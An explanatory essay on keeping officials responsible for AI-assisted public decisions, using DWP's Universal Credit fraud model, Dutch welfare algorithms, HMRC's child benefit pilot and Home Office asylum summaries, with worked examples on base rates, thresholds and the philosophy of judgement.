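# Human responsibility for AI-assisted official decisions: why systems produce outputs and do not exercise judgement

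## The principle and the terms it uses

Public authorities in many countries now use AI systems when deciding who receives a benefit, a visa, a tax refund or a place in care. Governments that do so tend to adopt the same principle, that the system only produces an output, while people judge the case and carry the responsibility. An output is whatever a system returns for a case, such as a score, a flag, a recommendation, a draft letter or an amount of money. Judgement means, roughly, weighing the reasons in a particular case and reaching a conclusion that one can answer for.

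Suppose a benefits officer at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry that runs most working-age benefits in Great Britain, opens a case and finds it flagged "high risk of fraud". The claimant has lived on Universal Credit, a monthly means-tested payment, for a year. The next payment goes out on Friday unless the officer stops it.

The principle makes two claims about this officer's position. The factual claim is that a calculation produced the flag, and nobody has yet judged whether this claimant should go without money. The claim about duty is that the officer and DWP are responsible for whatever the officer does next, and neither can pass the blame to the software.

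The second claim does not follow from the first. An officer who decided a case by tossing a coin would be responsible for the result because the law gave the officer the decision, not because coins cannot judge. The duty would remain even if the factual claim were false and a system could judge as well as a good officer, just as ministers answer for decisions that capable civil servants take in their name. The duty could also fail in practice even if the factual claim were true. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost between an AI system and the bureaucracy around it. They argue that AI does not make such sinks inevitable and blame the way people design the arrangements. If they are right, an authority that wants its officials to stay responsible has to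 organise the work to make that possible.

DWP runs a real system roughly like this for a different payment. Its transparency record *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025) describes a model that estimates the probability that a request for an advance (a repayable sum to live on until the first regular payment) is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. Unlike the officer with the flag, this employee sees no risk rating and does not know that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a control group of other requests to guard against human bias.

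"Real people always make the final call," a DWP spokesperson told Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Even if that is so, the model affects whose requests get a second look, and the final call does not undo that. Trendall reports DWP's finding that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although staff then rejected the two groups' referred requests at equivalent rates. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs from the department's most senior civil servant, put the number of flagged requests that staff had rejected at around 7,000 over three years. That number alone is not enough to calculate how often staff disagree with the model, because DWP withheld the scale of the model's use from the transparency record.

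### Official decisions, rules and discretion

An official decision is a decision about a person or body that a public authority makes under a power or duty given to it by law. One example is a benefits officer's decision to suspend a payment. Section 21 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets ministers make regulations for suspending benefits. Regulation 44 of the Decisions and Appeals Regulations 2013, which cover Universal Credit and three other benefits, provides that the Secretary of State "may suspend, in whole or part" a benefit where, among other circumstances, "it appears" that an issue arises about entitlement. Officers exercise this power on behalf of the Secretary of State, who does not see the file.

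Regulation 44 does not mention risk scores, so a flag has no legal force of its own. It can matter only by helping to make an issue appear to the person deciding.

Some laws leave an official no choice. A claimant with more than £16,000 in capital is not entitled to Universal Credit, and an officer cannot waive the limit. Discretion is the freedom the law gives an official to choose between lawful outcomes, and the word "may" usually signals it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, adds less obvious signs: a range of options, a broad standard such as "fit and proper person", or a requirement that the decision-maker first reach a "state of satisfaction".

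Strictly, applying a broad standard requires evaluation, which is different from choosing freely between outcomes. Under regulation 44 the officer does both, forming a view on whether an issue arises and then choosing whether to suspend. Under regulation 46 the Secretary of State evaluates but has no such choice, and *must* restore a payment suspended over doubts about entitlement once satisfied that it is properly payable and that no issues are outstanding. So the word "must" does not guarantee that a decision is mechanical. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, accordingly separates decisions on objective criteria from decisions that involve the exercise of judgement, and puts both discretion and evaluation in the second group.

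Authorities usually add their own guidance to the law. DWP's *Suspending Universal Credit* instructs staff to consider, before any suspension, whether it would put the claimant in hardship. Staff may suspend at once if entitlement is "indisputably in doubt", for instance because evidence definitely points to capital over the limit. If the circumstances are merely suspicious, the claimant first gets at least 14 days to supply information. A fraud flag alone seems to establish suspicion at most, so it may be a reason to ask questions but is a poor reason to stop the next payment.

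The same guidance has a rule that Universal Credit "cannot be partially suspended", although regulation 44 allows suspension in whole or part. Internal rules like this make thousands of decisions consistent, but they can also fetter discretion, which means unlawfully binding it in advance so that nobody really considers the individual case. A system's output can have the same effect if officers treat it as settling the matter.

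### Assisted and automated decisions

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after receiving a system's output. An automated decision takes effect without anyone considering the individual case. A person overrides an output when they depart from it in a particular case. The officer who sees the flag and lets the payment go out has overridden it. The DWP employee who approves a flagged advance has also departed from the model's classification, but without knowing that the advance was flagged.

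Authorities do not always place their own systems accurately on this line. In its record on the advances model, DWP states that "there is no automated decision making" and that humans make all payment decisions. Yet elsewhere in the record it compares the waiting time for flagged requests that staff later approve with that for requests "that are approved automatically", and finds a median difference of one day. If nobody looks at those other requests, their approval is an automated decision, even though it favours the claimant. DWP's assurance seems to hold for refusals, where claimants most need it, but not for the whole process.

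Three kinds of system recur in this work:

- A rule-based program applies steps that people wrote out beforehand, such as a statutory formula for a rate of payment.
- A predictive model estimates something unknown about a case, such as the chance of fraud, from patterns in past cases; New York City's *AI Primer* describes the underlying technique, machine learning, as a way to write "software by example".
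- A language model generates text in response to text, and an official might use one to summarise a file or draft a letter.

Some official documents describe systems as making decisions, which is in tension with the claim that systems only produce outputs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes "decisions" among the possible outputs in its definition of an AI system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide repeats this definition and accepts that automated systems can make a decision. When a system is to make an administrative decision under Australian legislation, OPC requires the legislation to authorise this expressly and a person to be nominated as ultimately responsible. The statute typically treats the system's decision as the decision of that person, who may be a minister or the head of a department.

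This is the clearest evidence that the two claims are separate. Under such a provision, Parliament holds a named person responsible for a decision that no human weighed. Whether that is acceptable surely depends on the decision. Few people would object to it for a payment formula, but OPC tells agencies to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before using it for discretionary or evaluative decisions.

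### Who can examine a bad decision

A claimant who thinks the officer got it wrong may have several places to go, and they do different things.

In judicial review, a court examines whether a decision was lawful, including whether the officer had the power to make it, took into account what the law required, and followed a fair procedure. The court does not ask whether it would have chosen differently. If it finds an error, it will usually set the decision aside and send it back to the authority, which may then reach the same result lawfully.

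A tribunal with power to review the merits considers whether a decision was "the correct or preferable one in the circumstances", in the words of the Digital Transformation Agency's definition for Australian departments. The agency that made the decision may carry out such a review internally, or the Administrative Review Tribunal may do so externally. In the United Kingdom, the First-tier Tribunal hears benefit appeals, but not every decision can be appealed. Under DWP's suspension guidance, staff change an award in certain cases instead of suspending it, and the guidance notes that the claimant will then have a right of appeal. This implies that there is no such right against a suspension alone. A claimant whose award is suspended can ask DWP to lift the suspension or can seek judicial review, which is a much bigger undertaking for someone whose income has just stopped.

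An ombudsman investigates maladministration, which is broader than illegality and includes delay, poor explanations and careless treatment. Ombudsmen can generally recommend remedies but not impose them. Some can open an inquiry without a complaint and look for faults that affect many cases, which is useful when software is involved because claimants rarely know that a model played any part. Auditors also examine the whole operation, usually with a focus on public money. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits central government in the United Kingdom, reported around 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances over 18 months, and DWP's model was part of the response.

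### From the IBM slide to current guidance

The best-known precursor of the principle is a page from an IBM training session supposedly held in 1979. Its writer argued that because a computer "can never be held accountable", it "must never make a management decision".

The page's origin is poorly documented. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a tweet of February 2017. The poster dated the page to 1979 and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched the collection several times and found nothing. Users of the forum Metabunk pointed out that IBM quoted the line on its website in January 2025 and credited a 1979 training manual, but without a copy in the archive this adds little independent support. They also deciphered text showing through the paper, in which the computer's responsibility is "to perform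 as pre-directed by the programmer" and its accountability is "none whatsoever". The page is probably genuine, but its date depends on the word of the person who posted it.

The slide is a weaker argument than its admirers suppose. If a computer cannot answer for a decision, that is a reason to make sure somebody else does, but banning computer decisions is only one way to achieve that. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley also attacks the premise. He takes the slogan to mean only that nobody can socially punish a computer, and argues that punishment is merely a means to an end and that people already monitor software more closely than staff and correct it more invasively. This is a fair point about preventing errors, but retraining a model gives the claimant neither the explanation nor the changed decision they want. In its guidance on *Contestability*, the Digital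 Transformation Agency accordingly asks Australian agencies to have a person who can answer questions in a court or tribunal about what an AI system did.

Governments today mostly accept the slide's premise and reject its conclusion. They let the computer take part and keep a person accountable.

The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* states, "People, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions." *New Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance available for Scottish public sector* (Fairless, 2026) announced the principles at the end of August 2026 as part of a set of guidance. Those responsible for a service should be able to understand AI outputs, challenge them and override them where necessary.

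The Australian version is longer and more hedged. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, part of its guidance on assessing AI projects, says agencies "should consider" mechanisms to ensure that the agency or the relevant decision-maker remains responsible, and that final discretion or judgement lies with the decision-maker "where appropriate". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* also requires agencies to register an accountable owner for each AI use covered by the national policy. That owner answers for assessing and monitoring the tool, which is different from answering for what happened to a particular claimant.

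Of the three, only New Zealand's February 2025 guidance on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) states the factual claim directly. Digital.govt.nz's *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI* says that such systems lack "human understanding, empathy and compassion" and cannot understand context, and that a human must be involved when officials use them for decisions. This is the riskiest way to defend the principle, because it depends on what systems can do, which changes quickly. The Scottish sentence would still be true of a system that understood context perfectly.

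### The order of the official's work

None of these documents sets out a procedure for the officer who has to deal with the flag and Friday's payment. The law and good practice together suggest an order for the steps. The order matters because careful thought about the individual case cannot make up for a lack of power to decide it in that way.

1. Check the power: does the law allow this decision, and does it allow a system to play this part in it?
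2. Check the kind of human involvement: must a person really consider the case, and does the officer have the time, information and authority to do so?
3. Check the tool: what does "high risk" mean, and how often is the flag wrong?
4. Decide the case: weigh the flag with everything else, including the hardship a suspension would cause, and override it if the reasons point the other way.
5. Give reasons that the claimant can understand and a reviewing body can test, and keep a record of them.
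6. Answer for the result, and put it right if it was wrong.

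## How data, design assumptions and objectives become an output

The "high risk of fraud" flag on the officer's screen is the result of a calculation. People chose almost everything that went into it, usually long before the claimant applied. They chose the data, in this case records of past claims. They made design assumptions about what those records represent, and they set an objective, which is the quantity the calculation maximises or minimises.

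Fraud flags often come from a predictive model called a supervised classifier. Its builders start with a table of past cases that has one row per case, a column for each known fact and a final column for the "right answer". A training program searches for a formula that reproduces the final column from the others. The formula then gives each new claim a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags the claim if the score is above a set level.

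DWP trained its model for Universal Credit advances on labels taken from the historic outcomes of advances, but it withholds nearly everything else about the training data. Much more is known about the welfare fraud models of Amsterdam and Rotterdam, because both cities gave journalists at Lighthouse Reports the code, and Rotterdam also gave them the model itself.

### Past cases and the "right answer"

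The authority's analysts or a contractor usually decide first which past cases go into the training data, and they tend to choose cases for which the authority already has an answer. Rotterdam built its model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* states that the training data consisted of welfare recipients whom the city had previously investigated; the city had no answer to record for anyone else.

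Sometimes outcomes are known only for the cases that an earlier decision selected, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), a paper on statistical software, encounters it in a model of how defendants behave before trial. The paper could test predictions only on defendants whom a court had released, and courts do not release people at random. Fraud teams do not investigate at random either. If they looked hardest at one neighbourhood, the training data will contain more of that neighbourhood's fraud, and the model will give its residents higher scores. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes how this can become a loop in policing, where extra patrols lead to more recorded crime, which then seems to justify the patrols.

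The remedy is to check some cases that nobody suspects. DWP's control group partly does this, since it includes a random sample of requests that the model scored as low risk. DWP does not disclose whether it adds those results to the training data.

The second choice is what counts as the right answer. Rotterdam labelled people "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but "yes fraud" included people who had broken a rule by accident. Amsterdam's model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", and the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

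In its fairness assessment of July 2025, DWP treats a flagged request for an advance as "confirmed to be fraudulent" when a member of staff refuses it. This reads a lot into a refusal, since the same document says that a refused claimant may ask for another advance and that the refusal does not automatically end the underlying claim. In a written answer to MPs in October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026), DWP also said that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the advances model only if the staff who review advances are not conducting fraud investigations. So if they refuse an honest claimant who could not prove an address, that claimant is counted as a fraud the model correctly identified, and may well be labelled the same way in the next round of training.

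A proxy is a recorded fact that stands in for the thing one wants to know, and it can be a reasonable substitute. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that treats a person's use of homelessness services as a proxy for homelessness. This misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. The researchers acknowledge the gap but argue that most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, especially in winter, which is why they chose a twelve-month period. That kind of argument is harder to make for staff refusals. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter from DWP to MPs, notes that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the true level of fraud in advances.

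The label may also change from one system to the next without much notice. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that DWP is testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Those reviews check whether a claim is accurate, so a "yes" from this model would presumably cover honest mistakes as well as fraud. An officer who reads both flags as "probable fraudster" would misread at least one of them.

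### Features and training

The other columns in the table are the features, the facts from which the model predicts. Analysts usually propose them, and lawyers or data protection staff may remove some. Amsterdam used 15 features, while Rotterdam used 315, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Austria's employment service sorted job-seekers into three tiers partly by gender and care obligations, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of another public employment system.

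Leaving a column out does not remove its influence if other columns carry the same information. The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the United Kingdom, reports in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that, after meetings and a visit to DWP, it was satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the advances model. Yet by DWP's own figures, the model was 2.27 times as likely to refer a non-UK national as a UK national. Some of the permitted features probably differ between the two groups, which is enough to produce different referral rates even without nationality as an input.

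Training then requires a measure of error, and a common one for models that produce probabilities is log loss. If p is the probability of fraud that the formula gives to a past case, the penalty is −ln(p) if the case is labelled fraud and −ln(1 − p) if it is labelled no fraud. A case labelled fraud that scores 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.22, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. The program adjusts the formula to make the total penalty as small as possible. Rotterdam's formula was a stack of 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions about a person, and the program fitted each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

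A "mistake" here is a disagreement with the label, so training adjusts the program to reproduce a caseworker's error just as it does to find a real fraud. The measure also penalises overconfidence about an honest claimant exactly as much as overconfidence about a dishonest one. Hardship does not affect the measure unless somebody accounts for it, for instance by giving some rows more weight than others.

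Amsterdam tried to make its model fairer by weighting the training cases. In a trial that had no consequences for applicants, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged. The city then retrained the model, giving Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among cases labelled investigation-worthy, and doing the reverse among the remaining cases. Most of the gap disappeared. But when the city used the new model on live applications in 2023, it was biased against Dutch nationals instead, and women received 22% more wrong flags than men. Investigations increased while the success rate barely changed, and the city shelved the project in November.

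Amsterdam even had to choose what "fair" meant. By one measure, the first model was harder on the Dutch, because 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and only 26% of the Dutch. The city decided to equalise a third measure, the share of everyone in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. That was a defensible choice about who should bear the model's mistakes, and the city made it while building the model.

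### What "90% accurate" hides

Suppose DWP told the officer that the model behind the flag was "90% accurate". The officer would learn very little from that figure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Out of 10,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent. The model flags 90% of these and 5% of the honest claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
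| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged claims are fraudulent, or about 27%. The officer needs this figure and has to ask for it, because "90% accurate" refers to the share of fraudulent claims that the model catches. The officer might reasonably have taken it to mean that nine in ten flagged claims are fraudulent.

The two figures are so far apart because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among honest claims produces many wrong flags. The share of fraud in the whole population is called the base rate. If half of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the same model would raise 4,500 right flags and 250 wrong ones, so about 95% of its flags would be right. The share of right flags can therefore be misleadingly high when a model is tested on past investigations, where fraud may be more common than in the whole population. In Amsterdam,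 more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the population.

Overall accuracy, the share of all claims the model classifies correctly, is no better a guide. In the example it is 94.9%, but a program that never flagged anybody would score 98%.

A flag is still a good reason to look at a claim, because it raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 27%. DWP says its advances model is 2.9 times as effective as a random control sample at finding fraud, but the share of flagged requests that staff refuse also depends on the base rate. If staff refuse 2% of the control sample, they refuse about 6% of flagged requests, and if they refuse 10% of the sample, they refuse 29% of flagged requests.

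### Where to put the threshold

The model produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to raise a flag. There is a standard way to work this out. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of a wrong flag (a "false positive") and C_FN the cost of a missed fraud (a "false negative"). Flagging the claim does harm only if it is honest, so the expected cost of a flag is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through does harm only if it is fraudulent, so the expected cost of no flag is p × C_FN. A flag is the cheaper option when

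(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and this rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The rule goes back to Elkan's 2001 paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong flag costs £300 in staff time and delay, and a missed fraud costs £1,200. The threshold is 300 / 1,500, or 0.20. If the authority then considers that a claimant whose payment stops may miss the rent, and values the harm of a wrong flag at £2,400, the threshold rises to 2,400 / 3,600, or 0.67. A claim that scores 0.35 is flagged under the first valuation but not the second, although the claim, the data and the model are the same.

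Someone has weighed hardship against loss before any official sees a case. It was probably a manager on the fraud team working with an analyst, and they may not have thought of it as weighing anything. Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients by score and referred the top 10%, around 1,000 people a year. With a quota like this, whether someone is investigated depends partly on other people's scores.

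In other cases the software sets the threshold. Scikit-learn, a widely used library for building models, uses 0.5 by default, which treats a wrong flag and a missed fraud as equally bad. Scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is "most likely not optimal" and gives a credit-risk example in which missing a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one. Elkan's formula gives a theoretical threshold of 1/6 for this example, but a comment in scikit-learn's code gives 1/5, a small error that developers could easily copy into a live system.

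The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad a wrong flag was considered relative to a missed case. Amsterdam flagged applications above 0.56. If a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a case is positive, the city considered a wrong flag about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case. But a model tends to score too high when the share of positive cases is much larger in its training data than in use. Lighthouse Reports concluded from the pilot that the threshold was probably too low.

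The formula also assumes that correct outcomes use no resources, although an investigation takes staff time even when it finds fraud. It further assumes that every wrong flag does the same harm, although a week's delay is an irritation to a claimant with savings and could mean an eviction notice for one without.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that once discretion is built into a system's design, reviewing its outputs "addresses effects rather than causes". He is mainly concerned with systems that adjust their own goals, and his central example is a fictional city, but the point also applies to a fixed threshold. The officer's review is still useful, because the officer has to consider hardship and knows things about the claimant that an average leaves out. But the officer cannot tell from the flag how cautious the designers made the system.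 A claim that only just meets the threshold is 67% likely to be fraudulent if the threshold is 0.67, but only 20% likely if it is 0.20.

### The same choices in a rule-based program

A rule-based program has no training stage, but its builders still choose data, make assumptions and pursue an objective. Even a check on the £16,000 capital limit for Universal Credit requires somebody to decide which accounts to count and which day's balance to use.

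HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax department, which also pays Child Benefit, wanted to find parents who had moved abroad and were still claiming. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a pilot that matched airline data against claimant records. The Home Office then passed on the details of claimants who appeared to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks, the pilot's threshold. The design assumption was that a gap in the travel data meant the claimant was out of the country, but the data did not always support it. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that the records included airline bookings that nobody had used.

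One safeguard was a check against PAYE payroll tax records, since a person on a British payroll probably still lives in Britain. HMRC moved this check to the end of the process for staffing reasons, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026). In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026), a minister conceded that, without the check, the exercise wrongly included some claimants, and said that HMRC had restored it and stopped suspending payments at the start.

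By then HMRC had suspended thousands of families' payments. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of 23,794 suspended claims were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. In a letter to MPs that September, HMRC (2026) accepted that it had made errors in its first use of the data. The matching rule used no machine learning, but the decision about where in the queue to put a check, made to save staff time, had much the same effect as lowering a model's threshold.

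### Summaries and drafts from a language model

A language model also begins with past examples, here an enormous quantity of text. Its developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The error measure is again log loss, so the penalty grows as the model assigns less probability to the token that came next.

Training a language model only to predict the next word produces a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until the second model scores its responses highly. The "right answer" in this method is whatever the raters approved of. Developers can often check sums and computer code automatically,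 but a summary of a long interview has no answer key, and a rater can judge whether it reads well far more easily than whether it omits something important from the transcript.

The authority then adds its own instructions, such as the summary's length and headings. The model takes in the instructions and the case file together and generates the summary one token at a time, drawing each token according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. This procedure does not compare the finished summary with the file unless the builders add a separate check.

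The Home Office has tested an AI tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, the tool uses a model based on GPT-4, so OpenAI had settled the training data and the approved answers before the Home Office wrote any instructions. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in pilots in 2024, decision-makers with summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. Sample checks found no effect on the quality of decisions.

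That last result is weaker than it sounds, because technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore does not show how those summaries would have affected decisions. The designers had also left out references from the summary to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users complained that they could not see where a statement came from, and only 42% of survey respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

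Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, objects that summarising asylum cases "necessarily requires omission, simplification, and selection". That applies equally to a colleague's notes. The group also objects that nobody outside knows whether the errors fall more heavily on certain nationalities or languages. This is more serious, because one tool can make the same kind of omission in thousands of files.

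Suppose an applicant says early in her interview that she fled in March. Much later she corrects this to May and explains that the interpreter had converted the date from another calendar. A summary might state that she "gave inconsistent dates for her departure". That is true, but without the explanation it looks like a reason to disbelieve her. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, applicants do not see the summaries, so she may never get the chance to correct it.

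In April 2026 a minister repeated the Home Office's position that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is only "an aid to case working" (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). That may be right about who decides, but if the official relies on the summary, an explanation missing from it can still affect the decision. Officials can question a sentence in the summary, but they have to go back to the transcript to notice an omission, and the summary was largely meant to save them from doing that.

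The wording of a drafting instruction is another choice that affects the output, because the instruction can contain the conclusion. A language model asked for a refusal letter will usually produce fluent grounds for refusal from whatever the file contains, and it would often do the same for approval if asked for an approval letter. If the template specifies a refusal before anyone has weighed the evidence, the draft gives the official reasons for only one of the possible outcomes.

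## In what sense a system does not exercise judgement

The fraud flag and the draft refusal letter both come from calculations that people designed. It does not follow that the calculation contains no judgement. A chess program is also a calculation that people designed, and it judges positions better than they do. Whether a system "exercises judgement" depends on what the phrase means, and in talk about officials it has at least three meanings:

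- **Skill** is reaching good conclusions on hard questions when the evidence is uncertain.
- **Authority** is using a power that the law has given to a particular person.
- **Answerability** is standing behind a conclusion, so that others can question you about it, blame you for it and make you put it right.

The officer who decides whether to stop Friday's payment seems to assess the claim, hold the power to decide it and answer for the decision, which is why the phrase "exercise judgement" usually covers all three. But even among people, the three are often separate. A retired fraud investigator may assess the claim better than anyone at DWP and still have no power over the payment. A trainee has that power on the first day and may use it badly. The Secretary of State answers to Parliament for thousands of suspensions without having opened any of the files.

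In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. He points out that many Americans may be able to make presidential decisions well, but only one at a time has the power to make them. He thought computers might acquire the ability, and that people could delegate the power to them. But he still thought the real worry about them was responsibility, because "one cannot sue a computer".

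### Skill: Weizenbaum's argument and Moor's reply

The classic case against giving judgement to computers is Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed that users thought it was intelligent. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the main passages, including one in which Weizenbaum argues that "judgment" is "not the proper word" for what a computer does, because a computer applies only logic and its calculation "could have only one outcome". This reason is weak, because many language models vary their answers to the same question, and the variation does not make them wiser.

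Weizenbaum's better-known argument has little to do with skill. He grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may get some of them right, but says they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took the book to deny that computers could reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) objected that he had set no limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a person, and so stays alien to some human affairs however intelligent it becomes. He opposed computer psychotherapy even if it "cured" people, because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects.

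Yet one of Weizenbaum's most quoted conclusions does depend on skill. He argues that because nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise, people "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" ties the conclusion to a premise about 1976, which could stop being true.

Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. He argued that an informed outsider can decide well, and that a computer may be good at choosing treatments for infections without having experienced one. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its advice acceptable in 75% of cases.

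Moor also explained that the evidence needed to show competence depends on how clear the standards for a decision are. In betting on horses, where the standards are clear, a long record of winners is enough even if the bettor cannot explain a single choice. The standards for grading are fuzzy. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", so anyone assessing the professor has to examine the reasons for them.

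### How systems now compare with people

Reading a heart scan has fairly clear standards, because later tests can often show who was right. It also requires much of what people ordinarily call judgement, since the signs may be faint or conflicting. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cites research in which doctors who used AI to assess such scans were more accurate. Moor (1979) compares a program with people more directly. The program DENDRAL could identify certain kinds of molecule from laboratory measurements at an expert level, even compared with the best human performance, although computers were at best novices across most of chemistry.

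So anyone who defends the principle by saying that systems lack skill has to specify the task at which they lack it. The defence could fail for official questions with clear standards, such as whether a claim will turn out to be fraudulent, because a system can build up a record of answering them correctly. A particular system's performance on these questions depends on its data, and success with heart scans is no evidence that DWP's model works well.

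The standards for deciding whether to leave a family without money while DWP investigates are fuzzy, and no later event shows that the officer chose correctly. Moor's test would therefore require examining the justifications. MYCIN could list the rules it had applied, but a language model generates a justification in the same way as any other text. A good justification shows that the model can argue the point, but does not show how it arrived at the output.

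Human judgement is a weaker benchmark than the principle implies. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein collect evidence of unwanted variation between professionals who judge the same kind of case. When underwriters at an insurance company priced the same risks independently, two of them typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. Among American judges who were assigned asylum cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Applicants got a human decision, but it depended heavily on which judge they were assigned.

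Coglianese and Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that human decision-making is itself a set of procedures with known defects, so the fair comparison is between a digital system and officials as they really perform. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards observe in *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) that officials who will consider nothing beyond their instructions decide much as a computer would. They add that if a decision requires only following a checklist, a computer may well do it better.

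Consistency is still only part of skill. *Noise* uses a standard formula for the error in a set of numerical judgements:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how widely the errors scatter around that average, measured by their standard deviation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disabled man needs 20 hours of care a week. Assessors would give him 20 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so their mean squared error is 25. A program always gives him 16 hours, so its mean squared error is 4², or 16. The program is more accurate by this measure, but it leaves everyone in his position four hours short. If the authority averaged the figures of two independent assessors, the mean squared error would fall to 12.5, below the program's. Averaging reduces noise but not bias, so running the program twice would still give him 16 hours.

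The formula also requires a right answer, here 20 hours. Without one, researchers can still measure how much officials disagree, but not how far they are wrong on average. A program that always treats the same file in the same way would then do best on the only available measure, consistency, even if its policy were terrible. This limits how much the evidence on noise can prove about discretionary decisions.

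Judges have begun to adjust their language, and Lord Sales defines AI partly by tasks that used to require "human intelligence and the application of on-the-spot judgment". He acknowledges that people decide on whim, sometimes without knowing it, and that a system can avoid this if its builders don't introduce biases of their own. But he thinks AI is poorly suited to evaluative questions such as whether a person is "of good character", and adds "certainly at the moment". That qualification is sensible, and it means that anyone relying on his view has to check whether it still holds.

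### Smith on reckoning

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith offers a way to reserve the word "judgement" for people, however well computers perform. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes judgement from "reckoning", the calculating ability in which computers excel. In the abstract of a talk, Smith defines judgement as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and accountable to the situation. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute by the computer scientist Mitchell, quotes his blunter version, that nothing matters to computational systems and "they don't give a damn". On this view, a system can judge only if it cares about the difference between right and wrong answers. Mitchell believes that Smith is still right, and counts even gold medals in mathematics competitions as reckoning.

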